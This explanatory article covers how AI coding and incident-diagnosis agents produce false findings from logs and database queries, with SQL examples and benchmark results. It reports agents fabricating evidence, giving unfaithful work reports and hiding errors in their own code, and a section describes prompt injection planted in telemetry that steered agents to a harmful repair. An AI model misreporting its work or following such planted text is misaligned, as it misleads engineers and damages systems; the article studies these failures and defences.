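# Hallucinated findings in agentic coding: how raw logs and database queries become false issues

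## What a finding is and the ways it can be false

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model, a system that generates text, to do software work. It reads and edits files, runs commands and queries databases, often for long stretches without supervision. Much of this work is investigation. A developer asks why a test fails, why a service has slowed down or whether a change is safe, and the agent looks for evidence and reports its conclusions. A *finding* is an agent's claim that something is wrong in a system, codebase or dataset, or its explanation of why.

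Some findings describe problems that do not exist. The agent may have misread a log, cited a measurement that no tool made, mistaken ordinary behaviour for a fault, or named a cause that its evidence does not support. All of these are usually called hallucinations, but that term is too broad for someone deciding whether to act on a report, because a check that catches invented measurements will miss an accurate measurement of something harmless that the agent reported as a fault.

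### How an agent investigates

An agent works in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent program first assembles a prompt, the text that goes into the model, from instructions, a list of available tools, a note of the working directory and the user's request. The model responds with either a message for the user or a request to run a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the program runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a message, which goes to the user as the agent's conclusion.

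The model therefore has access to the system under investigation only through *tool output*, the text that a command, query or file read returns, and it can work only from what is still in its prompt. Every model has a limit on how much text it can take in at once, and an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it answers. Once a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a condensed one, so an agent that read a log file early on may write its conclusion from a condensed version of what it read. Nothing in the basic loop compares that conclusion with the tool output. The loop ends when the model stops calling tools, even if it hasn't gathered enough evidence.

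An agent's investigation can run so long that few people will read it all, and most will read only the final message. *Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agent frameworks, all using the same underlying model, on the same 500 incidents from a simulated ticket-booking application. The three most accurate frameworks averaged between 45 and 54 rounds of tool use per incident, and each processed more than 1.5 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

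### What the agent reads

*Telemetry* is the records that running systems keep of themselves. OpenTelemetry is an open-source toolkit for producing telemetry, and its *Observability primer* distinguishes three forms. A *log* is a timestamped message that a service emits, such as a line noting that a request for the home page has started. A *metric* is a number aggregated over a period, such as an error rate or the share of processor time in use. A *trace* follows one request through the services that handle it and shows each step. Logs are found almost everywhere, and they are easy to over-interpret because a log message usually lacks context and isn't necessarily tied to a particular request.

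A *database probe* is a query that an agent runs to learn about a system's state rather than to serve a user. Agents run many of them because they don't know at first what a database holds. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (Liu, Ponnapalli et al., 2025) reports on 44 runs in which OpenAI's o3 model had to combine data from two separate databases. A run took 12.67 queries on average. About seven only explored tables and columns, about four attempted part of the answer, and 1.26 attempted all of it.

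An agent may guess what data means while exploring a database. *Supporting Dynamic Agentic Workloads* (2025) describes an agent asked to find anomalies in deliveries. It searches for tables with names like "delivery" or "delay", inspects their columns, and assumes that the delay is the actual delivery time minus the estimated one. It then runs that query and looks for an anomaly. If the numbers vary little, it considers whether another table would be better. The meaning of the columns remains a hypothesis throughout, and a result with no anomaly can lead to more searching as easily as to a report that all is well.

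*Root cause analysis* (RCA) means working back from the symptoms of a failure to the component and the fault that started it. *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is difficult because a fault in one component spreads along the dependencies between services and causes symptoms in others. In the benchmark used in that paper, a complete answer names the faulty component, the time the fault began and the reason, such as a memory leak. *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026) notes that logs can show what happened, but explaining why may require monitoring data, a map of how the parts connect, and expert knowledge.

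### Four kinds of false finding

A *false finding* is a finding that the system's actual state contradicts or that the agent's own records do not support. This definition deliberately includes unsupported findings that may turn out to be true. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) treated the two conditions separately when they studied claims that agents had retracted after users challenged them. They checked whether applicable evidence contradicted each claim, or whether its scope or certainty went beyond what the records established, and they warned that missing support does not prove a claim false. They left 56 of the 395 claims they collected unresolved because the records were not enough to determine the relevant state of the work.

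An agent can reach a correct diagnosis that its investigation doesn't support. *DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark for agents that diagnose faults in data systems, calls this a "lucky guess". *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) likewise describes agents that identified both the faulty component and the root cause with incomplete evidence. Whether a correct diagnosis was grounded may not matter for a benchmark score, but it matters to the engineer, because she has the report before she has the right answer and can't yet tell a lucky guess from a wrong one. Lu and colleagues make a similar point about on-call engineers, who need the evidence along with the label because repairs are based on the diagnosis.

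False findings come in four kinds, according to how the claim departs from the record.

A *misread observation* is real tool output that the agent misinterprets. Kim and colleagues call this "hallucination in interpretation" and describe an agent that imposes a coherent story on returned data instead of reading what the values indicate. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) lists 16 reasoning failures in RCA, including a narrower form of this error, confusing counters with gauges. A counter, such as total requests since start-up, only increases, while a gauge, such as memory in use, can rise or fall. An agent that mistakes a counter for a gauge may report its steady rise as runaway growth when the service has merely been running for a while.

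An *invented observation* is an event or value that the agent reports although no tool returned it. The closest category in Riddell and colleagues' taxonomy is "fabricated evidence", in which the agent asserts the existence of alerts, metrics, logs or traces that are absent from the evidence it received. They have a separate category for treating a simulated or assumed tool output as fact. An invention is easier to expose than a misreading once a reviewer searches the record, because there is no line to argue about, as there is with a misreading. But nothing in the report indicates that a search is needed.

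*Over-diagnosis* means presenting a real but harmless condition as a fault. *FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026) tests for it by giving agents trouble tickets about computer networks already verified as healthy. One ticket is about a gateway, the device connecting an office to the rest of the network, that supposedly drops out at random. A test machine reaches the gateway with no packet loss and its interface is stable, so the correct diagnosis is that nothing is wrong. Some agents kept probing until they found a benign condition that they could report as the root cause. Every observation in such a report may be accurate, but the agent wrongly judges the condition to be abnormal. To avoid this error, it needs to know what is normal for that network. For example, a block on traffic between two offices can be a fault on one network and deliberate policy on another. Lu and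 colleagues found a closely related omission in failed investigations, where the agent never compared the incident with an earlier healthy period and mistook a signal that was already there for evidence of the incident.

In an *ungrounded diagnosis*, the agent names a cause, right or wrong, without evidence that links it to the symptom. Yang and colleagues describe an application that played no sound. A delegated assessment suggested that one component of the audio chain might not be receiving data. In its final report, the agent stated as fact that this component produces a stream that "doesn't carry audio data". No test had isolated the component, and later diagnostics didn't isolate it either. A successful workaround bypassed several parts of the chain at once, so it didn't show which part was at fault. The stated cause may still be correct.

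These kinds overlap, and one sentence can contain several of them. They exclude two related errors. The first is a false claim of success, in which the agent reports that something works when it does not. This is more common than a false finding, and accounts for 235 of the 339 claims that Yang and colleagues classified. The second is inventing interfaces or packages, so that the agent's code relies on something that does not exist. Researchers at Columbia University's DAPLab, who built more than 15 applications with five coding tools, saw agents make up environment variables and access keys instead of asking for the real ones. Such defects are in the agent's own code, and running it will often expose them, unless the agent has also written code to hide the error. A false finding is a claim about a system that somebody else may have built and that may be working perfectly well, and people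 can believe it without running any program.

*LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) classifies a wider range of errors by the part of the agent's work in which they arise: reasoning, execution, perception, memorization, and communication between agents. An ungrounded diagnosis belongs under reasoning, where the survey places causal misattribution, and over-diagnosis fits best there too. A misread observation falls between perception and reasoning. The survey traces perception errors to faulty sensors and weak encoding of inputs such as images and sound, whereas a log line normally reaches a coding agent intact and the agent then misinterprets it. An invented observation can arise at several stages, since the agent may claim a step it never carried out, rely on a fabricated memory, or pass on another agent's false message. Sorting errors by stage helps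 people who build agents. A reader of a finished report usually cannot see which stage failed but can compare the claim with the record, and the four kinds of false finding are based on that comparison.

### A constructed example: the checkout service

In this constructed example, an online shop's checkout service logs 40 warnings of "connection reset, retrying" and 40 lines of "retry succeeded" in ten minutes. The agent then queries the orders database, finds 12 orders with an empty `shipped_at` field, and reports that a connection leak is losing orders.

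A connection reset is the abrupt end of a network connection. A connection leak is a defect in which a program keeps opening connections and fails to release them, until none are left. The tool output contains resets and orders without a shipping time, but no evidence of a leak or a loss. Any of the four kinds of error could have produced the claims that there was a leak and a loss.

For each of the 12 orders, the empty `shipped_at` field means that the database has no shipping time. The query found the orders in the table, so "losing" is the agent's interpretation. The agent would make a similar mistake if it counted the warnings as 40 failed checkouts, because each warning indicates another attempt.

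An invented observation would probably appear as a supporting detail. A leak implies a growing number of open connections, so the report might add that open connections rose from 20 to 200 during the ten minutes, even though no tool returned a connection count. A hurried reader would take this as the strongest evidence in the report, because it is the only number that bears directly on a leak.

Over-diagnosis can happen even when every detail in a finding is true. Networks drop connections, and programmers write retry code for that reason. Four resets a minute, each followed by a successful retry, may be normal for this service. Orders also wait between payment and dispatch, so a working shop will almost always have some with no shipping time. If the agent has not looked at an uneventful day, it cannot tell whether 40 and 12 are high, low or typical.

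Even if the resets are abnormal and the 12 orders are stuck, the diagnosis is still ungrounded. The agent has not checked whether any of those orders passed through a connection that was reset, and the shipping delay could begin in a warehouse system that is separate from the checkout service. The claim that a leak caused the resets is also unsupported, since a restarting server or an overloaded network device can reset connections too.

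The report could still be right. The matching totals of 40 do not show that every warning had its own success, because a retry that began just before the ten minutes could account for one of the successes and leave one of the warnings without any. A leak might first appear as exactly this kind of warning, and some of the 12 orders may be in trouble. The three query results give the agent good reason to keep looking, but they do not yet support the sentence it wrote.

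## How a log search or database query gives a misleading picture

In the checkout example, the agent saw both the resets and the successful retries, but it could easily have seen only the resets. Suppose the service logs a reset as a warning and a successful retry as routine information. An agent that searches the log for warnings and errors will find 40 resets and no successful retries, and a report that 40 checkouts failed will look well supported. The log and the search result are both accurate, but the search excluded the lines showing that the retries worked.

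The reviewer has to check the query to find an error like this, because the output itself is correct. Most false findings that begin this way are misread observations, where the agent ran a query that answered one question and took the result as the answer to another.

### Searching logs

Searching for error words is a sensible way to start on a log with millions of lines, but the results don't show how many operations ran in total. A list of 40 resets looks the same whether they occurred among 50 checkouts, which would be an outage, or among 400,000, which would hardly be worth a ticket. A keyword can also match lines that report no failure, as when a search for "error" returns "finished with 0 errors". *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of mistake in cancer data, where a search pattern for MALE also matched FEMALE and mislabelled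 patients.

Agents also cut their results short, because everything a tool returns takes up room in the prompt. If a search tool stops at 100 lines, an agent that counts the lines will report 100 errors whether there were 100 or 9,000. If those lines are the earliest matches, they can show a failure beginning and omit the recovery. In the tests that Ma and colleagues ran, any tool result longer than 10,000 characters went into a file, so the agent could still see the evidence if it opened the file.

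*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) examines where agents go wrong when diagnosing incidents in cloud software. Agents often didn't fetch available logs or metrics that would have settled the diagnosis, for instance because they requested 5 log lines instead of 50 to save space. Recent frontier models seldom ignored the evidence once they had it. Agents that examined fewer than four components succeeded less than 20% of the time, compared with over 60% for those that examined eight or more. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with agents failing because they fetched too little evidence.

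The order in which an agent sees the evidence also affects its diagnosis. Jha and colleagues took an agent's own investigation, moved the relevant components nearer the start without adding any information, and ran it again. The share of incidents that agents got right in most of their repeated runs rose by between 14% and 70%, depending on the model. The agents had formed a view from what they saw first and did not revise it. Two agents with the same evidence can therefore reach different diagnoses because they opened the files in a different order. Reordering the evidence this way is not a practical remedy, since it requires already knowing the answer.

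A search can also mislead by covering the wrong time range. Suppose a customer in New York reports that checkout failed at 14:00 on a July afternoon. The servers record time in UTC, which is four hours ahead of New York in July, so the failure appears in the log at 18:00. An agent that searches around 14:00 reads entries from 10:00 New York time. Anything it finds there, such as a backup job that slowed the database for a minute, becomes a possible cause. Relative dates can also select the wrong period. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (Rumiantsau and Fokeev, 2026) tests models on a retail dataset that ends on 31 December 2009. A query for "last quarter" that counts back from today's date finds no sales in that dataset, and an agent could report that the shop has stopped selling.

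An empty result is the easiest to read too much into. The event may not have happened, but the agent may also have misspelled the service's name, the system may have already deleted logs of that age, or the service may not log such events at all. In a database query, the agent may have guessed a stored value incorrectly. A search for orders with the status "failed" returns nothing if the database stores "FAILED". *Same Data, Different Schemas* (2026) describes a common class of model-written queries that run successfully but return only zeros, NULLs (SQL's marker for a missing value) or nothing, often because the model didn't know what the columns contained.

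A log search sometimes finds nothing because the agent's own code recorded the failure somewhere else. DAPLab describes an application in which the agent's code caught a failure and recorded it only in the browser's developer console. A later search of the server's logs could well find nothing, and the agent might then look for the fault in a component that works. One way to check is to run the same search, over the same log and the same hours, for something that certainly happened, such as a successful checkout. If that also returns nothing, the first empty result is not evidence about the system.

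### A test with the evidence held fixed

When an agent gathers evidence as it reasons, it's hard to tell whether a wrong diagnosis came from the evidence or from the reasoning. In *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (July 2026), Gopal and Krishnan separated the two by giving every version of the agent the same preselected metric readings and the same tools for consulting logs and traces. They used OpenRCA, the benchmark that Kim and colleagues also used, which presents each incident as a half-hour window of telemetry. One window holds about 2 gigabytes, far more than a model can read, so a script reduced the metrics in advance. For each metric, it computed a threshold from that day's readings, such as the level that only 5% of them exceed, and kept the readings that crossed it.

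The standard version of the agent listed every anomaly, grouped the anomalies by component and time, worked out a fault type for each group, selected a cause, and reviewed its choice. When selecting a cause, it favoured the component whose trouble began first, because a cause comes before its effects. Gopal and Krishnan then replaced all five steps with a short instruction to read the evidence and identify the root cause.

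The agent did better without the procedure. It diagnosed 22 of 78 faults fully correctly, up from 11, on one deployment of an online shop, and 19 of 70, up from 12, on a second. These gains are not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, and nearly every figure comes from a single run, so the study doesn't establish that procedures harm diagnosis in general.

On the second deployment, 44% of the start times that the agent gave under the procedure fell exactly on the edge of the half-hour window, against 24% without it. On the first, removing only the step that prefers the earliest anomaly cut the share on the edge from 53% to 15%, and the typical error in the start time from 700 seconds to 34. No fault in the benchmark began on a window edge, so in many cases the agent had reported the edge of its data as the time the fault began.

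Gopal and Krishnan suggest that the first readings in a window could still be abnormal from the previous fault, because faults on the deployment they audited were typically 26.6 minutes apart, which is shorter than the window. An agent that prefers the earliest anomaly would then pick up those leftover readings. Gopal and Krishnan did not test this explanation, although deleting the preference does link that preference to the pattern. If a report says the fault began in the first minute of the data, the hour before is worth checking.

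One incident from the study shows how a summary can omit evidence the agent has found. A shipping service was reading 2,410 megabytes from disk while a checkout service was reading about 15. The agent wrote down the checkout service's figure but described the shipping service's only as "very large fs reads". It then dismissed the shipping service because its trouble had started later, and blamed the checkout service. In another run, the agent had a written rule that set the threshold for this fault at 100 megabytes. It recorded both services' figures and identified the correct service.

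Preparing the evidence in advance can also mislead the agent. In one case the script applied a single threshold for resent network packets to every machine. It flagged a machine unrelated to the fault and missed the machines hosting the failing service, so the agent blamed the wrong machine for a disk problem. Rules about what the readings mean, drawn from diagnosed incidents on the other deployment, helped the agent most. They raised correct diagnoses from 11 to 28 of 78, and this gain held after correction.

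### A join that produces a false discrepancy

Database errors are easier to pin down, because the query is there to read. Most databases use the language SQL, in which a *join* combines rows from two tables. Take a shop with 1,000 orders of $100 each, all fully paid. Customers paid for 800 of them in one go and for the other 200 in two instalments of $50, so the payments table has 1,200 rows. An agent checks whether the payments match the orders:

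```sql
SELECT SUM(o.total)  AS ordered,
       SUM(p.amount) AS paid
FROM orders o
JOIN payments p ON p.order_id = o.id;
```

The query returns $120,000 ordered and $100,000 paid. The ordered total is too high because a join returns one row for every matching pair. Each of the 200 orders with two payments appears twice, so the sum counts its $100 twice, which adds 200 × $100 = $20,000. The payments total is right because each payment appears only once. An agent that misses the double counting could conclude that customers owe the shop $20,000 and write that up as a billing fault.

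Counting the rows exposes the mistake:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*)             AS joined_rows,
       COUNT(DISTINCT o.id) AS distinct_orders
FROM orders o
JOIN payments p ON p.order_id = o.id;
```

The query returns 1,200 rows but only 1,000 distinct orders, so the join has repeated some of them. Comparing both counts with the size of the orders table can also reveal missing orders, because this kind of join drops any order that has no payment. If the table held 1,000 orders and the distinct count were 950, the query would be leaving out the 50 unpaid orders that the agent was supposed to find.

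The corrected query adds up the payments for each order first, and only then joins:

```sql
SELECT SUM(o.total) AS ordered,
       SUM(p.paid)  AS paid
FROM orders o
LEFT JOIN (
  SELECT order_id, SUM(amount) AS paid
  FROM payments
  GROUP BY order_id
) p ON p.order_id = o.id;
```

Now each order matches at most one row, and both sums are $100,000. The `LEFT JOIN` keeps orders that have no payment. Using `SUM(DISTINCT o.total)` in the first query instead would wrongly give $100, because it adds each different *amount* only once and every order here costs $100.

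*Pipeline Denotational Design* (2026) calls this error the fan trap and describes a less visible form of it. Some tables keep every past version of a record, so a customer who has moved house twice has three rows. An agent that doesn't know this joins each sale to all three versions and triples that customer's reported spending. Counts and sums grow together, so the average sale still looks normal, and the database raises no error. The paper proposes catching the problem before the query runs, using the query's structure and a formal description of the tables, but someone must first have written that description.

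Double counting can happen without a join. The retail dataset that Rumiantsau and Fokeev used records the daily stock of each product in each shop. Models that had only the table definitions frequently added up the stock over all the days and got totals about 1,000 times too large. A person would probably notice the error, but in an automated report it could become a false alarm about overstocking.

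### Missing values, arbitrary samples, deleted rows and late copies

The NULL marker behaves in ways that surprise people as well as models. Suppose an agent wants to count the orders that the shop has not refunded:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders
WHERE id NOT IN (SELECT order_id FROM refunds);
```

If a single row in the refunds table has no order number, perhaps because it was a goodwill payment, the query returns zero. The agent could then report that the shop has refunded every order it ever took. The reason is that SQL treats a comparison with NULL as unknown. To decide whether order 5 is "not in" a list that contains a NULL, the database has to establish that 5 differs from every entry, and for the NULL it can't. The condition is therefore never true for any order, and the query keeps only rows for which it is true. A different form avoids the problem, because it looks for a matching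 refund and keeps the order if there is none:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders o
WHERE NOT EXISTS (
  SELECT 1 FROM refunds r WHERE r.order_id = o.id
);
```

*ESQ-Bench* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026), a set of 550 questions about business databases, gives `NOT IN` as an example of the plausible but wrong query to expect on questions about missing values. It also notes that Oracle's database, unlike its main competitors, treats an empty string as NULL. A query that worked on one company's system can therefore return a different result on another's.

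`LIMIT 10` tells a database to return at most ten rows. Without an `ORDER BY` clause, these can be any ten. They are often the oldest, since rows can be stored on disk in that order, and the oldest rows in a shop's database may well be test orders from before it opened. An agent that sees ten orders without an email address might conclude that the site has stopped collecting email addresses. If it runs the query again and gets different rows, it may think the data has changed. People who build benchmarks make the same mistake. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) reports that a benchmark marked an agent wrong in some cases only because its correct query returned rows in a different order.

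Many applications hide deleted rows instead of removing them, a practice called soft deletion. When a customer closes an account, the application fills in a `deleted_at` column in the customer's row but leaves the customer's orders unchanged. An agent may reasonably exclude deleted customers from its query. If it then looks for orders without a customer, it will find many of these "orphans" and may report that the database has lost records. Looking up a few of the missing customers without the filter will show whether their rows still exist. Reserved codes can also mislead an agent. In the dataset that Rumiantsau and Fokeev used, promotion number 1 means "no discount", but an agent could easily mistake it for a very popular promotion.

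A *replica* is a copy of a database that handles some of the reads and receives changes after a delay. If an agent counts orders in the main database and payments in a replica that is 30 seconds behind, the newest orders will appear unpaid. The missing payments will all be recent, which suggests lag. If the agent repeats both queries a few minutes later with the original cut-off time, a discrepancy caused by lag will disappear, but lost data will still be missing. Agents are likely to meet this problem whenever they compare two systems, as the agents did in the runs that Liu and colleagues studied.

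### How often a query runs and answers the wrong question

An agent can usually repair a query that fails, because the database returns an error message. In one comparison in *Querying an astronomical database using large language models* (2026), self-correction fixed all but one of the reported errors, excluding timeouts. It did not fix queries that ran but returned the wrong result, such as those that confused two columns with similar names. Asking a model to review a query helps somewhat. *DataTrace* cites an earlier benchmark in which models recognised a faulty query about 75% of the time but were much worse at identifying the fault.

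A model can write many queries that run but return the wrong answer. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, on 100 database questions. Of its queries, 84 ran, but only 20 returned the reference answer. Of those 20, 11 failed a check on the computation itself, for example because the query grouped by the wrong field and happened to get the same result.

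However, the figure of 20 is hard to trust, because some of the model's "wrong" answers were probably right. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) examined the answer keys of popular benchmarks, and Ma and colleagues quote an error rate of 52.8% for the question set that Dutta and Moharir drew on.

Mishra and colleagues took more care over their answer key by having a second author write each reference query independently. They also varied the size of the database, and accuracy fell as it grew. Of the Claude Sonnet 4.6 queries that ran without error, 87.4% returned the right rows with 10 tables, 74.9% with about 50 and 68.7% with about 170. Nearly a third of these queries therefore gave a wrong result on the largest databases. The databases are artificial, but 170 tables is not unusual for a bank or an insurer.

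Some misleading results come from missing facts about the data that no table definition contains. Rumiantsau and Fokeev gave Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 99 usable questions about the retail data. With only the table definitions, the models answered between 45.5% and 50.5% correctly. Adding a note of about four kilobytes on the data's conventions, such as the rule that daily stock must not be summed, raised this to between 67.7% and 68.7%. Both work for Cube, a company that sells software for recording such conventions, so they have an interest in the result. But they have published their data and code, and the gain is far larger than any difference between the models.

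These models had one attempt and could not look at the data first, as a working agent can. Ma and colleagues tested agents that looked first, on 104 questions that each required several databases. The best, GPT-5.5 running in Codex, was right 57% of the time. Among runs that finished with a wrong answer, a model acting as judge attributed 57% to a faulty implementation and 31% to a plan that could not have worked. A second judge put these at 44% and 42%, so the split is uncertain, but both judges found that choosing the wrong data was a much rarer cause.

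Newer models may do better than the ones tested in these benchmarks. The benchmarks count wrong answers but don't record how many of them an agent would have reported as a fault. Still, the results show that it is unsafe to assume a query is correct just because it ran.

### Text that outsiders put in logs

The records in all the cases above are genuine, but outsiders write part of most logs. When a web service records a failed request, it usually includes some of what the visitor sent. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out that a service should keep this text faithfully, and that doing so passes a stranger's words to everyone who reads the log. If the reader is a language model, those words can influence what it does next, which security researchers call prompt injection.

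*When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, August 2025) showed that text planted in telemetry can steer an agent's diagnosis. AIOps (AI for IT operations) agents investigate incidents in running systems and propose or carry out repairs. The researchers used three test applications that had no fault of their own, and planted text in their telemetry that gave a plausible but false explanation of a problem, along with a harmful repair. In 180 trials with two agent designs, the agents adopted the planted repair 90% of the time.

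Pasquini and colleagues found that the agents often added true details from their own investigation, such as the exact version of the server software, which the planted text had not contained. A reviewer who checked only these details would have found them correct, even though the diagnosis came from the attacker. The models tested were GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, both old by now, and the newer GPT-4.1 resisted more often. The 90% figure is therefore a poor guide to how current agents would perform.

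As a defence, Pasquini and colleagues propose removing outsiders' text before the agent sees it. The operator identifies which parts of the telemetry can contain such text, and a filter replaces them with neutral labels. The agent then learns that a request named an unknown user but never reads the name. This is practical because telemetry has a regular structure and diagnosing an incident rarely depends on what users typed. In the researchers' tests, the filter blocked the attacks and the agents did their normal work as well as before. The filter protects only the fields the operator has identified, and the researchers recommend that a person check its patterns.

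*Agent-Native Telemetry* (2026) goes further and proposes redesigning telemetry for agents, partly because ordinary logs mix users' text with the system's own messages. Neither masking nor redesigned telemetry covers everything an agent reads. Support tickets can also contain hostile text, as *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) notes, and they are hard to mask because their purpose is to give the user's account of the problem. Masking can also hide the cause of a bug when the input itself triggers it. If checkout fails only for customers with an apostrophe in their name, an agent that never sees the names is missing the most useful evidence, and someone will have to look at the original log lines.

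## How agents misread the data they get back

An agent can run the right query, get accurate data back and still misread it. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that investigated why a telecom system had slowed down at about 02:15. It found the right time window but blamed a machine called os_022, because its count of network errors had jumped further than any other reading. That counter is noisy whenever the system is busy. The real cause was an overloaded processor in a container, a sealed-off environment in which a program runs. The container's processor use had risen only modestly in absolute terms, but it was normally near zero, so the rise was large for that container. The agent compared the sizes of the jumps without knowing what was normal for each reading.

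Engineers make the same mistake. Huang and colleagues' paper also describes a case from a large cloud provider, in which an engineer saw active database sessions fall from 391 to 52 during a slowdown and concluded that the database was closing connections. Fixing the database didn't help. Processor use in a container had risen from 1.6% to 98%, and the drop in sessions was incidental. The engineer noted that session counts fluctuate with load, and six days later used the lesson to resolve another incident quickly. An agent won't have such a note for its next incident unless someone provides it.

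### The OpenRCA benchmark

The telecom incident comes from the benchmark introduced in *OpenRCA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which Gopal and Krishnan also used. It has 335 failures from three systems (a telecom database, a bank and an online marketplace) and 68.5 gigabytes of logs, metrics and traces. The raw records come from an annual competition in automated operations. Xu and colleagues narrowed them to 412 failures, and three engineers then checked whether the telemetry supported each one's recorded cause. They removed 77 because the telemetry was missing, pointed to no cause, or pointed to a different one.

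Each question asks for one or more of the three parts of a full diagnosis (component, start time and reason). The agent gets the point only if it gets every requested part right, with a minute's leeway on the start time. It receives a list of all the possible components and reasons, which an on-call engineer wouldn't have. The labels give each failure's cause but not the path from the cause to the symptoms. Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026) set out to supply that path in *OpenRCA 2.0*.

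An answer can be marked correct and still contain a false finding. One question about the bank asked only which component had failed. The agent correctly named a server, Tomcat01, but added that it was losing network packets and might have a memory leak. The recorded cause was network latency, meaning that data arrived late. The answer got full marks because the question hadn't asked for a cause, but an engineer who acted on the full answer could have wasted time looking for a memory leak.

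Because of the volume of telemetry, Xu and colleagues split the work between two agents in a system they call RCA-agent. A *controller* decides what to look at next and interprets the results. It sends prose instructions to an *executor*, which writes Python code, runs it over the telemetry and replies with a prose summary. The controller has standing advice to look for anomalies first, then decide which are real faults, and only then choose a cause. The best model they tried in RCA-agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 11.34% of the questions correctly, and no model correctly answered any question that asked for all three parts.

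With this design, the controller can misread a result because it doesn't know what the executor did. Suppose it asks for the average response time during the incident, but the executor's code averages the whole day. The executor reports that response times look normal. The controller hasn't seen the code or the individual readings, so it rules out a slowdown that the telemetry shows.

### What went wrong in 1,675 runs

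Kim and colleagues ran five models on all 335 incidents, for a total of 1,675 runs of about 11 steps each. The models, all from 2025, were Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini, GPT-OSS 120B and Solar Pro 2. Each model answered between 3.9% and 12.5% of the questions correctly, and the researchers wanted to know why the rest went wrong.

The researchers couldn't read that many runs by hand, so they used another AI agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.5, to analyze them. It first described whatever failures it noticed, without a list of categories. The researchers merged its descriptions into 12 types of failure, which they call pitfalls, and wrote a yes-or-no question for each, such as "Did the agent misinterpret what the data means?" Claude Code then went through the runs again with these questions, and the researchers checked its classifications before including them in the final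 results. A run could have several pitfalls, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Pitfall | What happened | Overall | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination in interpretation | The agent misread what the data meant | 71.2% of runs | 66.9–79.5% |
| Incomplete exploration | It skipped a relevant component or metric | 63.9% of runs | 53.7–73.5% |
| Symptom as cause | It took a symptom for the cause | 39.9% of runs | 34.2–45.4% |
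| Code generation error | Its code did not run correctly | 27.2% of runs | 1.8–65.5% |
| Limited telemetry coverage | It relied on one kind of telemetry | 26.9% of runs | 12.2–39.3% |
| Timestamp error | It analysed the wrong time window | 23.3% of runs | 14.0–33.9% |
| No cross-validation | It did not check its conclusion against another source | 18.6% of runs | 11.9–35.4% |
| Instruction-code mismatch | The executor's code did something other than what the controller wanted | 18.8% of steps | 0.5–25.5% |
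| Meaningless repetition | The agent kept repeating an approach that had failed | 8.3% of steps | 0–17.6% |
| Misattributed evidence | The controller misunderstood what the executor's results represented | 3.4% of steps | 0–6.4% |
| Step exhaustion | The agent ran out of steps | 4.1% of runs | 0–10.4% |
| Out of memory | The program crashed for lack of memory | 2 of 41 bank incidents | not given |

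The most common pitfall was misreading an observation. The second most common was incomplete exploration, which often meant ignoring a whole type of metric. An agent would study processor use but never look at the network, even though its instructions listed the network metrics. Gopal and Krishnan noticed similar behaviour in their runs, where the agent often left some of the available files unopened.

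Misreading data is a separate problem from writing faulty code. Gemini 2.5 Pro's code failed in only 1.8% of its runs, and it had almost no communication errors between controller and executor, but it still misread data in 66.9% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4 had code errors in 65.5% of runs and misread data in 79.5%, only about 13 points more than Gemini.

The 71.2% figure counts runs with at least one misreading, and a run has about 11 steps in which to make one. Some misreadings may not have affected the answer. The researchers also asked the analyst a broad question, and a stricter one would have produced a lower figure. The analyst was itself a language model interpreting long records, a task the study found models do badly. The researchers checked its work as a safeguard, but they don't report how often they overruled it.

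The three communication errors are even harder to compare with the rest because Kim and colleagues counted them per step. Their counts and percentages imply a base of about 2,150 steps, but the whole study had around 18,600.

### Better prompts and better communication

Kim and colleagues tried to reduce these errors with two prompts, which they tested on 70 of the bank tasks. They used Claude Sonnet 4 because it had scored lowest. One prompt made the controller write down a hypothesis for every type of metric, so that it couldn't skip the network metrics. The other described the common pitfalls and told the agent to avoid them.

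With the first prompt, the agent began to consider metrics it had previously ignored, such as memory use, but it misread the data about as often as before. With the second, it mentioned the warnings in its reasoning and then made the mistakes anyway. Neither prompt noticeably improved its diagnoses. The test used only one weak model, and a stronger one might make better use of the same advice, but the result is a reason to be sceptical of instructions such as "do not misinterpret the logs" in an agent's prompt.

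Kim and colleagues then changed what the two agents passed to each other. The executor now returned its code and complete output, including any error messages, along with its summary. The controller sent its full analysis and the overall goal with each instruction. In the earlier example, this would let the controller see that the code had averaged the whole day.

Communication errors fell for all four models tested, by about 15 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 14 for GPT-5 mini. Each step used about a quarter more tokens, but the agents needed fewer steps, so total token use barely changed and runs took 22.3% less time.

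The change had little effect on diagnosis. Out of what appear to be 41 bank incidents, GPT-5 mini went from none fully correct to two, Gemini 2.5 Pro from one to three, and Solar Pro 2 from two to three. Gains this small could easily be chance, and the agents still got more than nine in ten incidents wrong. The change is still worth making because it saves time and because a reviewer can check a conclusion more easily when the code is next to it.

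Kim and colleagues conclude that prompts won't eliminate misreading and suggest adding a separate component that checks the agent's interpretations against the raw data. A later section covers such checks.

### Is the framework to blame?

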